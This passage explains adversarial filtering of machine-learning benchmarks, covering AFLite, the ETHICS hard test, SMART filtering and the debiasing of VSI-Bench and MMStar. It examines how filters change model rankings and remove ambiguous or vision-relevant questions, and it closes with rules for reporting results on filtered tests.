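On MultiNLI, the large drop in the partial-input score is evidence that the filter weakened cues in the second sentences. On QNLI, that score barely changed, so most of the 16-point drop must have another cause. The filter may have removed cues that involve both the question and the sentence, or it may have removed clear examples. Neither dataset has a random subset for comparison.

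### Eighteen adversaries on four datasets

Phang and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the adversary. They ran their version of AFLite, described earlier, on SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Their 18 pretrained models ranged from a small network that scored 60.2% on MultiNLI to one that scored 90.8%.

The researchers used each model in turn as the adversary. They fine-tuned it on a small part of the training data, used its embeddings to filter the validation set, and then tested separately fine-tuned copies of all 18 models on the remaining examples. They averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

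Stronger adversaries generally left harder test sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the part the strongest adversary left, where guessing gives about 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed well above chance. The researchers suggest that the models had not mastered those two tasks to begin with, so there were fewer easy examples to filter out.

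The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, most of all on the two NLI datasets. After filtering with strong adversaries, nearly all NLI scores were between 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over that range would be only 0.6 points apart. If 2,000 pairs remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance alone could reorder many of the models. On the multiple-choice datasets, the better models still tended to score higher, but their exact order varied.

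Models also did worse on tests filtered with their own pretrained base. When the adversary started from the same pretrained network, nearly every model fell several places in the ranking. None rose, and the weakest could not fall because they were already last. The SNLI results of Le Bras and colleagues fit this pattern. RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points on the data filtered with BERT and by 5.6 points on the data filtered with RoBERTa. A low BERT score on a test filtered with BERT, such as *HellaSwag*, therefore overstates how hard the test is for other models.

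Sentences that people write to fool a particular model can have the same effect. RoBERTa-large was the adversary in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored well below chance on both rounds, while most other models scored near chance. In a 2022 abstract, Phang and colleagues extend their warning about unstable rankings to a third method, in which a program alters words in existing examples.

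The filter also selected examples on which people disagree. A pair counts only if at least three of its five labels match, so agreement cannot fall below 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MultiNLI set and 73.2% on the pairs that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary. On SNLI, it fell by almost the same amount, from 88.1% to 73.2%. The pairs deleted in the first round had about 90% agreement whichever model was the adversary.

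Low agreement can mean that a label is wrong, that a sentence is ambiguous, or that the example is difficult enough for careless people to get it wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell these apart. They suggest collecting more labels for disputed examples and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide. They also suggest combining several adversaries, which might reduce the penalty for any one model but would take more computation and would still tend to select disputed examples.

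### A hard test set for moral judgements

The ETHICS dataset shows how filtering can reverse a comparison. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. One task is to decide whether an excuse for not walking someone's dog is reasonable. The researchers trained small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 80% of the candidate examples, measured the errors on the other 20%, and repeated this with five different splits. The examples with the highest average error became the Hard Test set.

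| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| BERT-base | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0 | 44.1 |

BERT-base beats GPT-3 by 12 points on the normal test but loses by 8 on the hard one. This may show that BERT-base depended on cues it learned from training on the dataset. GPT-3 saw at most 32 examples in its prompt, so it had little chance to learn those cues. But a smaller version of BERT helped choose the hard examples, and the penalty for being related to the model used for filtering could produce the same reversal.

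The gap between the two tests also exaggerates the effect of filtering. The researchers removed the hardest examples, drew the normal test from the rest, and then gave it an extra round of label checks. The normal test is therefore easier and cleaner than a random sample of the original data. A random sample with the same label checks as the hard set would have been a better comparison.

### Removing only what every model gets right

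A more cautious filter deletes a question only if it is easy for many different models. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) uses seven open models from different organisations and counts a question as easy if all seven answer it correctly with confidence above 0.8. The method keeps a random tenth of these questions and deletes the rest, so that the test can still show whether a future model has lost the ability to answer easy questions.

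It also deletes questions that all seven models answer correctly, and with the same confidence, when shown only the answer options. The paper treats this as a sign that the question was in the models' training data, though cues in the options could have the same effect. Finally, it deletes half of each group of near-duplicates. Together with some initial cleaning, these steps removed 69% of ARC (science questions), 43% of MMLU (questions on 57 subjects), and 34% of CommonsenseQA.

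The ranking of 29 models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.95 and 0.98 on the three datasets. The formula at the start of this section explains much of this. If every model gets the deleted questions right, all scores fall and the gaps between them grow, but the order stays the same. Weaker models that miss some of these easy questions can still change rank. AFLite, by contrast, deletes examples that are easy for its one adversary, including some that other models get wrong.

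The paper also reports that scores on the filtered tests agree better with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845 on ARC, while a random subset of equal size gave 0.774. On the other two datasets, the filtered test's correlation was within 0.01 of the random subset's, so only ARC supports the claim. The method does not detect wrong labels, which the paper warns may make up a larger share of the remaining questions.

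### Training a text-only model on the test questions

Requiring agreement among models protects the ranking, but it still deletes questions whose core feature is clear. Brown and colleagues avoid this in tests about pictures and videos by hiding the visual input from the adversary, which then cannot find a question easy because the picture is clear. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
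2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and answers of four parts.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth once.

Every question x gets a bias score s(x). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For a question with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's number is. The average of s(x), minus the same model's score before fine-tuning, shows how much the model learned from patterns in the test itself. Brown and colleagues computed these gains before rounding:

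| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After | Learnable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos, and CV-Bench, which asks about objects in images, have the largest gains. Both generate questions from templates, which makes patterns easy to learn. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of 42. In VSI-Bench, dishwashers average 90 cm in their longest dimension with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a model can estimate their size without the video. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) also finds that average object and room sizes are enough to solve a significant part of VSI-Bench.

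MMMU, a collection of questions with images from many academic disciplines, has a different weakness. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but fine-tuning on the test's text barely helped Qwen2-7B answer them. Models therefore seem to answer these questions from general knowledge rather than from patterns in the test.

Models can also learn the patterns in VSI-Bench from training questions built with the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 of these questions about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement did not depend on the videos.

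### Pruning VSI-Bench

To remove the exploitable questions, Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite's loop into Iterative Bias Pruning, which ranks questions by bias score and deletes the highest-scoring ones until it has removed a set number or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. On VSI-Bench, they computed the scores with their faster model, which uses hand-designed features.

They made the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with a separate filter for each type of question instead of this loop. A filter might, for example, delete questions about objects close to the average size for their category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it.

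The first drop is largely by construction, since the filters target questions that a model can answer without the video. Brown and colleagues therefore also compared the gap between the two scores with the gap after random removal:

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions left | Gap | Gap after random removal at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 12.4 | – |
| Automated, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 4,130 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
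| Automated, same share of each question type | 2,360 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Automated, same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 2,362 | 14.5–14.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

Automated pruning did better than chance when it worked within each question type, but it achieved about half the improvement of the hand-written filters. The simpler automated version, which deleted fewer questions, had almost no effect.

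The hand-written filters are imprecise. The scores before and after filtering imply that the fine-tuned model averaged 64.3 on the deleted questions with the video and 55.5 without it. Since the video raised the score by almost 9 points, the filters discarded many questions that do test vision. They also deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The new test therefore measures a different mix of skills, and Brown and colleagues advise against using it as a direct replacement for the original.

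The improvement also depends on the model. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, and by 4.3 for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B. These two models had the highest original scores without video. For the other five models, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. InternVL3-9B also moved from fifth place to third in the ranking by scores with video.

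MMMU served as a negative control because there is little to learn from its text, so pruning should have little effect. After the loop deleted 100 of its 900 questions, the gap for one model rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. When 100 questions were removed at random, in 1,000 trials, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so pruning did no better than chance. The researchers call this control weak because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, where pruning was supposed to help.

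A different adversary would have deleted different questions. The language model's top 200 choices and the feature-based model's top 1,000 shared only 68 questions, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two lists used different scores, which may explain some of the difference. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the Stress-Test on the pruned benchmark, so the deletions may have created new patterns that went undetected.

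Later users have read too much into small drops on the new version. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models' scores each fell by 6.3 points, from 62.7 to 56.4 and from 63.3 to 57.0, and takes this as evidence of real spatial understanding. But the score of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which was only 35.9 on the original, also fell by 6.3 points in tests by Brown and colleagues. Scores for the two *Ouroboros-Spatial* models without the video, on both versions, would be much better evidence.

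### What remains after a blind filter

MMStar shows how well such filtering can work when people also check the result. Its makers excluded questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then chose the final 1,500 by hand. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMStar with and without the images. On 20.2% of the questions, the three models together were no more accurate with the image than without it.

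The three models' combined accuracy was the same with and without images on 303 questions (20.2%), but most of these matches are coincidence. When the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions, the two accuracies still matched on 17.0% of them. The 3.2-point excess is statistically significant but small, and it is largest in mathematics and in science and technology, where general knowledge is most likely to help. All three models answered only 26 of the 303 questions correctly without the image, and all three got 164 wrong both with and without it.

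The audit also found 134 questions on which every usable answer was the same option, but not the official one. Some of these official answers are probably wrong, but others may be correct, because the models often make the same mistake. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Someone has to check the questions before correcting or deleting them.

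Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This rule deletes many good questions because models guess them correctly. If four models guess independently on four-option questions, at least one will be right on 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, of them. With yes/no questions, the figure is 94%. The remaining questions also depend on which models are compared, so adding a model can change the others' scores.

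### Rules for using a filtered test

Results on a filtered test set should include each model's score on both the full and filtered sets, and the share of each question type that the filter deleted. Readers can then see whether the models' ranking has changed and whether the two sets still measure the same skills.

Test filtering should use several adversaries from different model families, none of which shares a pretrained base with a model under test. If the ranking of models depends on which adversary did the filtering, the test cannot support a claim that one model is better than another. It is safer to delete only the questions that are easy for every adversary, and keep a sample of those, than to delete every question that any one adversary gets right.

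A filter's effect should be compared with the effect of removing questions at random. The random removal should be repeated many times, as on MMMU, because a single small subset can change a ranking by chance. Repetition gives a range, and a change inside that range is no evidence that the filter worked. The comparison should use a measure such as the gap between scores with and without the image, rather than average accuracy. Random removal leaves average accuracy about the same, so almost any filter that deletes easy questions will lower it more, whether or not those questions contained cues.
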